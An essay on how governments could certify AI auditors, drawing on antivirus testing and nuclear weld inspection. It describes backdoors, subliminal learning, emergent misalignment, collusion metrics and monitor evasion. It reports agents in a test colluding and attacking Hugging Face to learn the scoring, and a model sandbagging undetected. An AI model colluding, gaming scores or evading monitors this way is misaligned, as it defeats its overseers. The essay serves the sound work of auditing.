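This is straightforward for an automated auditor, as long as its agents can't look up anything published after the freeze. The certifier should otherwise leave the auditor's normal tools connected, to avoid the confusion over online services in the antivirus tests.

Human auditors are harder to freeze at a given date because they keep reading about new flaws. Someone else could follow the procedures they deposited, but this would leave out the auditors' own judgement. The examiner could instead test the auditors themselves in the few weeks between a flaw's discovery and its publication, if the discoverer agrees. This requires quick work and a lot of discretion, and nobody should delay a warning about a model already in use to make time for the examination.

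Malware testers get thousands of new samples in a week. New classes of flaw may appear only a few times a year, so a certifier might need several years, or results pooled from many auditors, to get a usable figure. Also, many of the antivirus samples were probably new variants of old families. AV-Comparatives took care to include varied samples, but the frozen scores still mix new instances with new classes. An auditor's score on new classes alone could be much lower.

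The sample is biased in two directions. AV-Comparatives pointed out that malware which products detect on arrival may never become widespread, so a test on widespread new malware can make products look worse than they are. Similarly, a flaw that existing audit methods catch immediately may never become known as a new class. But a flaw that nobody can find will never enter the test, which makes auditors look better than they are.

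### Choosing between two auditors

The following example is invented. Auditor A finds 90% of the flaws from known classes and 30% of those from held-out classes. Auditor B finds 75% and 60%. Assume for now that each finds novel flaws at the same rate as held-out ones. If a share *k* of real flaws falls in known classes, their overall detection rates are

$$D_A = 0.9k + 0.3(1-k) \qquad D_B = 0.75k + 0.6(1-k)$$

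| Share of real flaws in known classes | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.705 |
| Two thirds | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.675 |

A certifier who tested only known classes would prefer A, which leads by 15 percentage points on those classes. Once the held-out score is included, the choice depends on a share that nobody knows precisely, and A's lead is very small if that share is 70%. A government that mainly fears deliberate sabotage should prefer B, since a saboteur will avoid the published classes.

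The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the auditors find novel flaws as often as held-out ones. If both find novel flaws only half as often, they tie when known kinds make up half of all flaws rather than two thirds, and at 70% A leads by 0.675 to 0.615. If neither finds any novel flaws, A is always better. B's advantage matters only to the extent that success on held-out classes carries over to novel ones. The example also assumes that both auditors raise equally few false alarms and that all flaws do equal harm.

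Each score also needs to be based on a reasonable number of models. Suppose auditors A and B each examined ten held-out models, and A found three flaws while B found six. Even if the two were equally good, each with a 45% chance of finding any one flaw, B would lead by three or more about one time in eight.

A government that can afford both auditors can use both. If the auditors missed flaws independently, together they would find 97.5% of known-class flaws and 72% of held-out ones, or about 90% overall when *k* is 0.7. Real auditors share methods and blind spots, so the true figures would be lower. Still, combining different detectors did help against malware. Oberheide and colleagues' system, which combined ten antivirus products with other tools, detected 98% of their samples, compared with 83% for a single product.

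### How the examination can go wrong

If details of a held-out class leak, scores on it will rise towards the known-class scores, and later candidates will do better than earlier ones. Examiners can also check candidates' working notes for signs of a leak. A candidate who tests for an obscure flaw in the first ten minutes, with nothing in the model's behaviour to suggest it, has probably heard about it. Version 1.3 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* includes a useful precaution. If solving a technical problem means showing a vendor the test samples, the testers may postpone the test until they have samples the vendor doesn't know.

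A class of flaw can also stop being unfamiliar without any misconduct, because candidates remember it. AV-Comparatives used to send vendors the samples their products had missed. Its *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that 100 days later many vendors detected the entire test set. Examiners should assume that a held-out class is no longer unfamiliar after one use, especially if candidates get detailed feedback. They could give only a score at first and explain it once they have moved the class to the published group.

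A vague brief may reward candidates who hand in long lists of findings and flag nearly every model, including many clean ones. In the 2011 antivirus tests, Qihoo's product detected more of the later malware than any other, but it had flagged 25 clean files in the August false-alarm test, compared with 3 for ESET's. AV-Comparatives lowers the awards of products with many false alarms. Examiners could likewise mark down auditors who raise many false alarms, or limit each candidate to three findings ranked by confidence.

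Held-out classes that differ from the published ones only in name are harder to notice, because auditors score well on them. If every auditor scores about the same on published and held-out classes, the auditors may have general skill, or the classes may be nearly identical. To find out which, examiners can run the standard tools on the held-out models without an auditor. If the tools alone do as well as they did on the published classes, the examination hasn't tested anything new.

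### The objection that someone imagined the held-out class

A sceptic could still object that the examiners thought of every held-out class of flaw. Examiners and auditors read the same papers and worry about similar things, so an auditor may be good at guessing what an examiner would invent. Holding out more classes doesn't remove this problem, because the examiners have to think of those too.

This is correct, and secrecy won't fix it. Examiners can reduce the problem by asking people from other fields to devise some of the flaws, and by including flaws that arose by accident. The frozen test reduces it further, since its flaws aren't limited to those the examiners could think of when the auditor deposited its methods. But someone still has to discover each flaw before a test can include it.

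The held-out score is still useful, because the auditor faces much of the difficulty that a novel flaw would present. The auditor doesn't know what to look for, and it makes little difference to them that the examiner does. An auditor who succeeds only on published classes of flaw will do badly on this examination, whereas a test on known classes can't reveal that weakness.

The held-out score can also help a government narrow its estimate of an auditor's overall detection rate. If 70% of real flaws are in known classes, A's known-class score alone puts its overall rate anywhere between 0.63 and 0.93. If novel flaws are at least as hard to find as held-out ones, A's range narrows to between 0.63 and 0.72, and B's is between 0.525 and 0.705.

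That condition is plausible on average but not guaranteed. For example, AuditBench's accidental flaw was new but easy to see. A government can reasonably use the held-out score as a working upper estimate for novel flaws, as long as the certifier keeps checking it against flaws people discover later.

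## Assessing the auditor's reasons for trusting a method

Besides examining auditors, certifiers can ask them to explain in writing why their method should detect a flaw and when they expect it to fail. If the reasoning is sound, it may also apply to flaws that no examiner has planted.

The most developed system of this kind is for inspectors of nuclear plants, who look for cracks in pipes by sending ultrasound into the metal and studying the echoes. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), led by nuclear operators, first published its rules in 1995. The fifth version, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (April 2026), describes how a panel of independent experts should "qualify" an inspection, meaning confirm that it is fit for its purpose. The panel considers trials on test pieces with deliberate defects (the equivalent of test models)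 and a written argument called a technical justification.

### What a technical justification contains

Inspectors can't rely on trials alone because they would need too many defects. To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 95% of one kind of crack, they would have to find 59 out of 59 cracks in a trial. They might then need another 59 for cracks at a different angle or in a different metal. A technical justification reduces the number needed by giving reasons why a method that finds the cracks in the trial should also find others.

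ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Technical Justifications* (2010), which ENIQ has since revised, explains how to write one. In outline, the writer has to:

1. State a precise claim. In ENIQ's example, a procedure will reliably find fatigue cracks that run around a stainless steel pipe, are larger than 5 mm by 15 mm and tilt by no more than 5 degrees, in pipes of a given range of diameters and thicknesses.
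2. List everything about the pipe, the cracks and the equipment that could affect the result, and pick out the "essential parameters", which affect it significantly. The qualification holds only while these stay within stated ranges.
3. Explain the physics, such as why the chosen beam angles suit the expected cracks.
4. Support the explanation with calculations, laboratory work and experience from other plants.
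5. Identify the cracks that should be hardest to find, and admit any weaknesses.

The panel can then concentrate its trials on the hardest cracks. It needs less testing when the argument is stronger. ENIQ suggests that reasoning alone may be enough for a simple weld in a carbon steel pipe, but that inspecting certain stainless steel welds for stress corrosion would probably require extensive trials. Any limitations go on the certificate, which might cover finding cracks but not measuring them.

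ENIQ also recommends testing the procedure separately from the people who will use it. For the procedure, it prefers open trials, in which inspectors know where the defects are but have to explain every result in detail. Blind trials can then be used to test the people. A certifier of AI auditors who did the same could tell whether an auditor failed because the method was unsuitable or because the auditor used it badly.

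ENIQ qualifies a procedure only if the procedure spells out its decision steps, because the results might otherwise depend too much on one expert's experience. An auditor who meets a novel flaw may have to abandon the procedure and improvise. A justification of the procedure provides no evidence that they would improvise well, so it can't replace a score on held-out flaws.

### Known, postulated and unexpected damage

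The scope of a qualification depends on what engineers expect to go wrong. ENIQ distinguishes three situations:

- Specific: inspectors have found a defect in one component, and similar components could have it too.
- Postulated: engineers think a component could develop a certain type of defect, perhaps because similar components have had it, but they don't know its exact characteristics.
- Unspecified: nobody has found or postulated a defect, or identified a process that would cause one. Operators inspect the component as a precaution or because a standard requires it.

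ENIQ considers qualification impossible in the unspecified situation. By the same rule, an AI auditor's certificate could cover known kinds of backdoor, and perhaps kinds of flaw that researchers have predicted but not yet seen in a commercial model. It couldn't cover novel flaws, though the auditor could still look for them.

An operator can extend a qualification to cover a new type of defect after it appears. ENIQ accepts that a few trials, or reasoning alone, may be enough if the essential parameters are the same or similar. The equivalent for an AI audit method would be to check whether a newly described flaw leaves the same trace as the flaws for which the method already has a justification.

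### Unexpected cracks in French reactors

In 2021 EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, checked the safety injection pipes at the Civaux 1 reactor during a ten-yearly inspection. These pipes carry emergency cooling water to the reactor, and the inspectors were looking for thermal fatigue, meaning cracks caused by repeated temperature changes. The ultrasonic method was qualified for this purpose, according to IRSN (2022), the public institute that then advised the French nuclear regulator. Nobody had anticipated stress corrosion in these pipes, because their stainless steel was not very sensitive to it.

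Stress corrosion generally occurs when a metal is under mechanical stress and in contact with a fluid that attacks it. The cracks can be very fine, winding and branched, whereas fatigue cracks are more regular.

The inspectors detected unexpected echoes near the welds. A timeline from EDF (2022) lists thermal fatigue as the first hypothesis. EDF then cut out sections of pipe, and in December 2021 laboratory analysis identified stress corrosion. Simon (2024), in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, a presentation for the regulator ASN, said the cracks had been "accidentally discovered".

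The old method could detect these cracks, but inspectors could misread the echoes. A weld's shape also produces harmless echoes, so inspectors took further measurements to decide whether an echo came from a crack, but these couldn't reliably identify stress corrosion. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) reports that earlier inspections of two reactors at Chooz had produced echoes that inspectors classified as spurious. EDF shut both reactors down, and new checks soon found signs in one of them similar to those at Civaux.

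IRSN found a clue in the old inspection reports. At the second ten-yearly inspection, inspectors had attributed some echoes to the weld's shape that they had not classified that way at the first. This was inconsistent, because an echo caused by a weld's shape should appear at every inspection. AI auditors should likewise keep their records so that, when someone describes a new flaw, they can re-examine oddities they had dismissed.

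EDF changed the inspection method twice. It first made the old method more sensitive and estimated crack lengths more cautiously. Dubois (2023) reported in *Stress Corrosion Cracking Affecting Some French Reactors* that this produced many false positives. IRSN (2023) concluded that the adjusted method could neither detect stress corrosion reliably nor measure its depth.

EDF then developed a new method that uses a probe with many ultrasonic elements, records the signals and turns them into images. With the original method, inspectors moved a single-element probe by hand and didn't record the signals (IRSN, *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF*, 2023). The new method can measure cracks deeper than 2 mm to within 1 mm, although analysts need special training. EDF began using it in July 2022, before completing the method's qualification (EDF, 2022).

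By February 2024, inspectors had examined 972 welds, mostly with advanced methods, and found 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm. EDF thought the main cause was stress from layers of hotter and colder water in certain pipes. But inspectors also found cracks in repaired welds on pipes where this layering was not a problem. One crack at the Penly 1 reactor, in a weld that had been repaired twice, was 23 mm deep.

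The inspection programme therefore included some welds on pipes that engineers thought less vulnerable, to check whether the engineers were right. AI auditors could copy this by spending part of each audit on behaviour they expect to be normal. Dubois similarly recommended inspecting components important to safety even if nobody has identified a way for them to degrade. Operators can follow this advice even where ENIQ would refuse a qualification.

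### A justification for comparing activations

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning is a good AI method to try this approach on. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a readable trace of its subject, apparently because the model overfits. An ENIQ-style claim might be that, given the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, the method will identify the broad subject of the training if nearly all the examples concern one subject.

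A simplified calculation shows what the method can detect. Suppose that a flaw in the earlier model adds $f$ to the activations of both versions. Fine-tuning then adds $g$ on all text, and a further $u$ on text that contains a trigger. If a share $q$ of the auditor's sample passages contain the trigger, the average difference is

$$\bar{\delta} = (f + g + qu) - f = g + qu$$

The earlier flaw, $f$, disappears in the subtraction. Effects in a real network don't add up so neatly, but comparing the two versions still can't reveal an old flaw that fine-tuning left exactly as it was.

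In this calculation, $q$ is zero if the backdoor's trigger is a strange phrase that appears in none of the sample passages, so the auditor sees only $g$. The method then works only if training on the backdoor also changed how the model processes ordinary text.

| Situation | What an auditor should expect |
|---|---|
| Narrow training on false facts | A readable trace of the subject |
| Backdoor planted by narrow training | Possibly a trace of the subject, but not necessarily the trigger |
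| Narrow training mixed with plenty of unrelated text | A weak trace or none |
| Flaw that arose during broad training | Probably no readable trace |
| Flaw already in the earlier model | No trace, unless fine-tuning changed the flaw |
| Harmless training on a narrow subject | A readable trace, but no flaw |

The last row matters because the method detects narrow training, not harm. An auditor who finds a trace of cake recipes in a cookery assistant still has to test whether anything is wrong with the assistant.

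The method requires white-box access to both versions, and their activations have to be comparable layer by layer. The auditor also needs to know that the earlier version is genuine. A dishonest developer could plant a flaw, fine-tune the model on something harmless and then present the flawed version as the original. An independently published copy of the original would prevent this, but many commercial models have none.

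For this method, the essential parameters probably include the amount of unrelated training text, the size of the model and the layer at which the auditor compares activations. The justification should give the range of each parameter in which the method has been tested. Outside those ranges, the auditor needs new trials.

Examiners should also test whether the method fails where the auditor predicts it will. For example, they could plant a flaw in the earlier model, fine-tune that model on harmless material and give the auditor both versions. If the auditor can still name the flaw from the activation difference alone, the justification is wrong or incomplete. Either the fine-tuning changed the flaw, or something about how the examiners built the model revealed it.

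An auditor's justification can also change how a government should interpret a good score. Suppose an auditor finds nine of ten planted flaws, all by comparing the model's activations with those of an earlier version. A government that reads only the score would be impressed. If it also reads the justification, it will realise that the score is of little use for an audit in which the developer withholds the earlier version.

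### Justification without an established theory

Critics could object that ultrasonic inspection rests on known physics, while AI auditing has no comparable theory. Engineers can often calculate the echo from a crack at an angle they have never tested, but nobody can calculate how a new kind of flaw would change a large language model's activations. An AI auditor's justification for trusting a method might therefore be little more than a plausible story about past successes.

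This is a strong objection to claims that a method will work on unfamiliar models. The proposal that overfitting causes the trace was tested on only three models. In the TrojAI competition, methods that worked on image models often failed on language models. Certifiers therefore shouldn't let AI auditors substitute reasoning for trials as freely as ENIQ lets inspectors. ENIQ itself advises that trials matter more when other evidence is limited.

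But knowing the physics helps inspectors less than the objection suggests. ENIQ acknowledges that tested models of ultrasonic echoes are less widely available for austenitic welds, the kind in the French pipes, so inspectors may have to rely more on test pieces. The mistake at Civaux also began with a wrong expectation about how the steel would degrade, which no theory of ultrasound could have corrected. Physics was more useful afterwards, when engineers could explain why the old method was poorly suited to winding, branching cracks.

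Supporters of written justifications can reply that stating a method's blind spots is useful even without a theory. This is clearly right for flaws in the earlier model. Because the method relies on subtraction, it misses those flaws even if the overfitting explanation turns out to be wrong. A government that knows this can have someone audit the earlier model separately or ask for a method that doesn't need an earlier model.

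The reply is weaker for blind spots that nobody has noticed. EDF's original method had a stated purpose, but inspectors still dismissed echoes from a kind of crack they weren't expecting. A published list of blind spots can also help a saboteur choose where to hide a flaw. Certifiers could publish the general limits and keep some details confidential, such as how much unrelated text it takes to hide the trace.

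Assessors may also reward good writing. ENIQ acknowledges that justifications rely more heavily on the expert judgement of the people who write and assess them. Certifiers can reduce this risk by asking for predictions before the trials. For instance, they could describe how they planted ten flaws, tell the auditor that the method missed three, and ask which ones. An auditor who picked three at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of being right, so a correct answer would be good evidence that the auditor understands the method's limits.

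## Updating the tests as models and audit methods change

An examination covers the flaws that examiners had planted by a certain date, and a written justification covers the kinds of model on which someone has tried the method. Both go out of date as researchers discover new flaws and developers change how they build models. A certifier therefore has to keep revising the test suite, in roughly this order:

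1. Watch research papers and incident reports for flaws that no test model has.
2. Decide which of them to admit as new classes.
3. Build test models for those classes and pilot them on auditors who won't sit the examination.
4. Link scores on the new suite to scores on the old one by keeping some test models in both.
5. Retire tests that candidates have learned or that turn out to be faulty.
6. Re-examine auditors who already hold a certificate.

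### Four discoveries from 2025 and 2026

Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported in February 2025 (published in *Nature* in January 2026) that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was unexpected because the training data contained only insecure code. An auditor who read that data would have checked the code the model wrote and perhaps nothing else.

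Test models with emergent misalignment now exist. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe this kind of misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so an auditor who asks only a few questions can still miss it.

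Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in July 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then continues lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats too, although the data never mentions them. Searching the training data was one of the best methods in the Marks game, but this data contains no telltale words. Examining a model's activations on the data may not help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's activations on 512 examples of such data and on 512 ordinary number lists, and found no sign of the animal.

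These test models are fairly easy to make. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on numbers from a teacher model that preferred pandas. The trained model then named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for models trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

The third discovery was that a model can acquire a backdoor, including both the trigger and the bad behaviour, by generalising from harmless examples. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. Nobody could have found this backdoor by looking for suspicious examples in the training data.

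Researchers have begun to test whether triggers that were not in a model's training data can also set off its flaw. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was an instruction to write everything in capitals, using related instructions such as writing in bold or *not* writing in capitals. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) built a model that writes code with security holes when its prompt implies that other AI agents are involved. They trained it on nine kinds of hint, and it also misbehaved in 97.6% of trials with five kinds it had never seen. A version trained on three kinds did so in only 18.5%. The first version's training examples were both more numerous and more varied, so either could explain the difference. In both studies, an auditor who listed only the triggers in the training data would have missed others that worked.

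The fourth discovery came from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents that should have had no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the tests' scoring worked.

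The agents cooperated more than expected. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One of the investigators wrote about the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence. Nobody seems to have built a test that reproduces it, though researchers have studied collusion in simpler settings.

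The first three discoveries each came with a test model, because the researchers had created the flaw to study it. After an incident, examiners must first find out what went wrong. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to analyse most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts with AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They also studied behaviour, not the training that led to it. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

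### Admitting and piloting a new class

A newly discovered flaw may fit an existing class. If flaws are grouped by the method that would find them, a hidden preference for pandas belongs with other hidden preferences. But an auditor that searches the training data for such preferences will miss one that the model picked up through subliminal learning, from number sequences that never mention pandas. Examiners could therefore treat subliminal learning as a new way to produce a known class of flaw and report scores on it separately.

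One recipe may need more than one entry. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that the right audit depends on where in the network the trait is carried. In language models, a preference for a single word depended on the output layer, and auditors could detect it afterwards by looking for words that had become unusually likely. A tendency to agree with users' false statements depended on the rest of the network, and none of the four audits he tried detected it in either of two model families.

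Examiners also have to decide how much confirmation they need. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in models they trained through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works. A certifier need not wait for the dispute to be settled, because LoRA is common (Sheshadri and colleagues used it for AuditBench) and an auditor may well meet models trained with it.

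A pilot should first confirm that the model has the intended flaw. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested a recipe for emergent misalignment on models of different sizes. The recipe worked strongly on a model with 32 billion parameters and hardly at all on one with 14 billion. Even in the larger model, broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the number of weights trained with LoRA increased, while the model wrote insecure code more often. An examiner who used a smaller model to save money might get one that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal, and would then wrongly mark candidates down for not finding broad misalignment.

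The pilot should use the version of the model that candidates will receive. Developers often compress a model before releasing it, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Masud and Shefa compressed their panda models in two standard ways. One raised the rate of panda answers to about 64% and the other lowered it to about 29%, although their rounding errors were almost the same size. Both preserved over 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, so an auditor who measured only that change would have expected little difference in behaviour. Compression hardly affected models that had learned the preference from text about pandas. The experiment covers only one preference in one small model, but piloting the test on the release version takes little extra work.

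### What a change of architecture breaks

Researchers developed most interpretability tools on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats applying these tools to other designs as an open question. Those designs include Mamba, which updates a running internal state as it processes input, and diffusion models, which refine their output over repeated passes.

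Tools can at least be transferred between more similar models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran unlabelled prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then used the map to transfer tools made for the first model, such as a sentiment probe, to the second. They tried this on 110 pairs of models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and concluded that people can reuse such tools using only a few unlabelled prompts.

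However, the map works only for the kinds of data used to fit it. That could be a serious weakness in an audit, because the inputs that trigger a flaw may be very different from the prompts the auditor used.

Auditors may also need to adjust their tools when they move to a new kind of model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text and treated the remaining differences as evidence of a backdoor. This still worked when the suspect was a Qwen model and the clean one was a Llama model, which splits text into tokens differently. But the researchers used two measures of difference, and the one that worked better within a model family was the worse of the two across families. An auditor who applied the method across families without testing it again would have kept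 the wrong measure.

There is less evidence about designs that differ more. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), researchers expected many standard tools to work on a diffusion model that is otherwise mostly an ordinary transformer, but they struggled to get the logit lens to work well.

Looped transformers are a more pressing case. An ordinary transformer passes text through a stack of layers once for each new token, whereas a looped one runs it through the same block of layers several times. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each loop goes through stages like those of an ordinary model's full stack, so some of what is known about ordinary models may carry over. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) examines eight looped models with five methods but describes this kind of analysis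 as still in its infancy. The eight models differ in whether they receive the prompt again on every loop, so "looped" may cover several architectures that examiners should test separately.

Looping also affects methods that rely on a model's written reasoning. Many models write out steps before they answer, and an auditor can check those steps for signs of cheating or deception. With more loops, a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The theoretical paper *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how a single written token could summarise many consecutive steps, although ordinary training might not teach a model to do this.

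Updating the tests became a practical concern in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* that OpenAI used looping in part of the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned overall, but says these results show the need for audit methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

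Reasoning may become harder to monitor even without looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a certifier who waits for an announced change of architecture before re-testing will miss a decline that has another cause. It would be safer to re-test methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning whenever a major new model comes out.

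Less legible reasoning would also make it harder to discover new flaws. METR had the agents' written reasoning when it investigated the July incident. Without that reasoning, investigators might have known what the agents did but understood much less about why.

### From single models to groups of agents

An auditor who tests a model only on its own may also miss behavior that appears when the model seems to be working with other agents. Wang and Mannby's coding model wrote no security holes in 108 trials when it appeared to be working alone. When the prompt implied that other agents were involved, the model wrote security holes in nearly all of 108 trials, even if the prompt also said that a person would review the code.

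They then showed an AI auditor a mix of the model's outputs from both situations. When asked whether the model had a hidden policy, the auditor said yes in all ten runs on the flawed model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one. When asked to name the trigger, it was right in nine runs on the flawed model and never named other agents as the trigger on the clean one. This supports giving auditors credit for explaining a flaw rather than for saying that one exists. It also suggests adding a simple test to audits that gives the model the same tasks alone and in an apparent group. The prompts only described other agents, though, so nobody knows whether the model would behave the same way in a real group.

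A harder test would need several models that actually interact. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave groups of agents a joint task, such as arranging hospital transfers, and gave some of them a private channel. They measured collusion by how much worse the group did at the task:

$$\text{loss} = F(x_{\text{normal}}) - F(x_{\text{coalition}})$$

Here $F$ scores the result for the whole group, $x_{\text{normal}}$ is the result without collusion, and $x_{\text{coalition}}$ is the result when some agents coordinate for their own ends. The coalition counts as colluding if the loss reaches a chosen threshold.

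Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude once they had a private channel, even when not told to. But agents that planned in writing to collude often didn't follow through, so an auditor has to check both messages and actions. An examiner could use this setup to plant collusion by instructing some of the agents to collude. The clean cases could include groups that use a private channel without colluding.

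### Comparing scores across suites and architectures

Revising the tests makes scores harder to compare across years. If candidates found 70% of the flaws last year and 60% this year, the new suite may be harder or the new candidates may be worse. Including some of the same models in both suites helps to show which. If both years' candidates found 80% of the flaws in the shared models, they are probably about equally good, and a score of 60% on the new suite is equivalent to roughly 70% on the old one. If this year's candidates found only 70% of the shared flaws, they are probably worse than last year's.

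This comparison depends on keeping the shared models secret. If one of ten leaks and all the candidates find its flaw instead of half, the average score on the shared models rises by five percentage points. The new candidates will look better than they are, so the new suite will look harder than it is and the examiners will raise scores too much. Shared models also can't provide a comparison for an entirely new class of flaw, because the old suite had nothing like it.

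For a new architecture, the examiners need a bridging study, in which auditors look for the same flaws in the old architecture and the new one:

1. Plant several flaws in both architectures and adjust the training until each flaw appears about equally often in both.
2. Prepare clean models in both, with a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning.
3. Divide the auditors at random, so that each one meets a given flaw in only one architecture, with the same time and access.
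4. Have some auditors use their full set of tools and others only ordinary conversation.

Matching the flaw matters more than matching the recipe used to plant it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers used the same recipe to plant a backdoor in a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. The trigger was a phrase that cited an internet standard. The Qwen model seemed to respond to the name of the standard, and the Llama model to the word "per" in front of it. A detector tuned on Qwen still correctly classified all four models in the Llama trial, but an examiner who used the Qwen trigger as the answer key for Llama would have marked a correct answer wrong.

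Masud and Shefa have a practical way of matching strength. They trained a second set of models on open statements about pandas, saved a copy after every step, and chose the copy whose preference was closest to that of the first set.

The conversation-only group's results help show what has changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that auditors using conversation alone find 40% of flaws in the old architecture and 38% in the new one, while those with full tools find 75% and 45%. The tools' benefit has dropped from 35 percentage points to 7, so the tools probably work much less well on the new architecture. If both groups had done much worse, the flaws would probably be harder to notice in the new architecture.

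In AuditBench, the closest existing material, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, but both are transformers, and they differ greatly in size as well as family. Examiners could start with open looped models such as Ouro and Huginn. They can't yet build a faithful copy of Astra, because OpenAI has only promised to share more about its architecture. In the meantime, a certificate should list the architectures the auditor was tested on, just as an inspector's qualification lists the metals and pipe sizes it covers.

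### Retiring a test that no longer works

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether AI models could fix real software bugs. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select 500 good ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

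OpenAI had audited 138 problems (27.6% of the test) that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests reject correct solutions that differ in unimportant details | 35.5% |
| Too wide: the tests require something the problem didn't ask for | 18.8% |
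| Other | 5.1% |

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If a model could solve none of them fairly, it could honestly score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would therefore have been weak evidence of greater skill. The true maximum may be lower, because OpenAI audited only the problems that were difficult for o3.

The problems, which came from public software projects, had also leaked. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact wording details for at least some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the problem never named, which it recalled from the project's release notes. OpenAI sells models that compete on such tests, but an outside research group, Epoch AI, also rates this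 one "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

An examiner's answer key for AI auditors can be too narrow, accepting only the examiner's name for a flaw, or too wide, expecting auditors to report a behaviour that the brief gave them no reason to report. When good auditors keep missing a flaw, examiners should check the test model before blaming the auditors. When every auditor suddenly succeeds on a model, examiners should check for a leak.

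Examiners can test automated auditors directly for leaks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns to get other models to recite the solutions. An examiner could similarly tell an AI auditor the name of a test model, without giving it access to the model, and ask what the flaw is. If the auditor can name the flaw, that test model should move to the practice material and no longer be used to link suites.

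### How far behind a certificate falls

Even a well-run cycle leaves certified auditors untested on recent discoveries. Suppose that researchers discover $c$ new classes a year and examiners need $L$ years to turn one into a test. The examiners revise the suite every $T$ years, so on the day of an examination it is on average $T/2$ years old. If certificates last $V$ years, the average one is $V/2$ years old. The average auditor is then untested on

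$$c\left(L + \frac{T}{2} + \frac{V}{2}\right)$$

discovered classes. With four new classes a year, half a year to build a test, annual revisions and three-year certificates, that is 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5), or 10.

| Policy | Average number of untested classes |
|---|---|
| Illustrative case above | 10 |
| Revise the suite every six months | 9 |
| Build tests in three months | 9 |
| One-year certificates | 6 |
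| One-year certificates and revisions every six months | 5 |
| One-year certificates, annual revisions, examinations held just after each revision | 4 |

Shorter certificates help most in this example. The last row is better than the one above it, even though the examiners revise the test half as often, because nobody takes an old version. But the examiners have to test everyone at about the same time.

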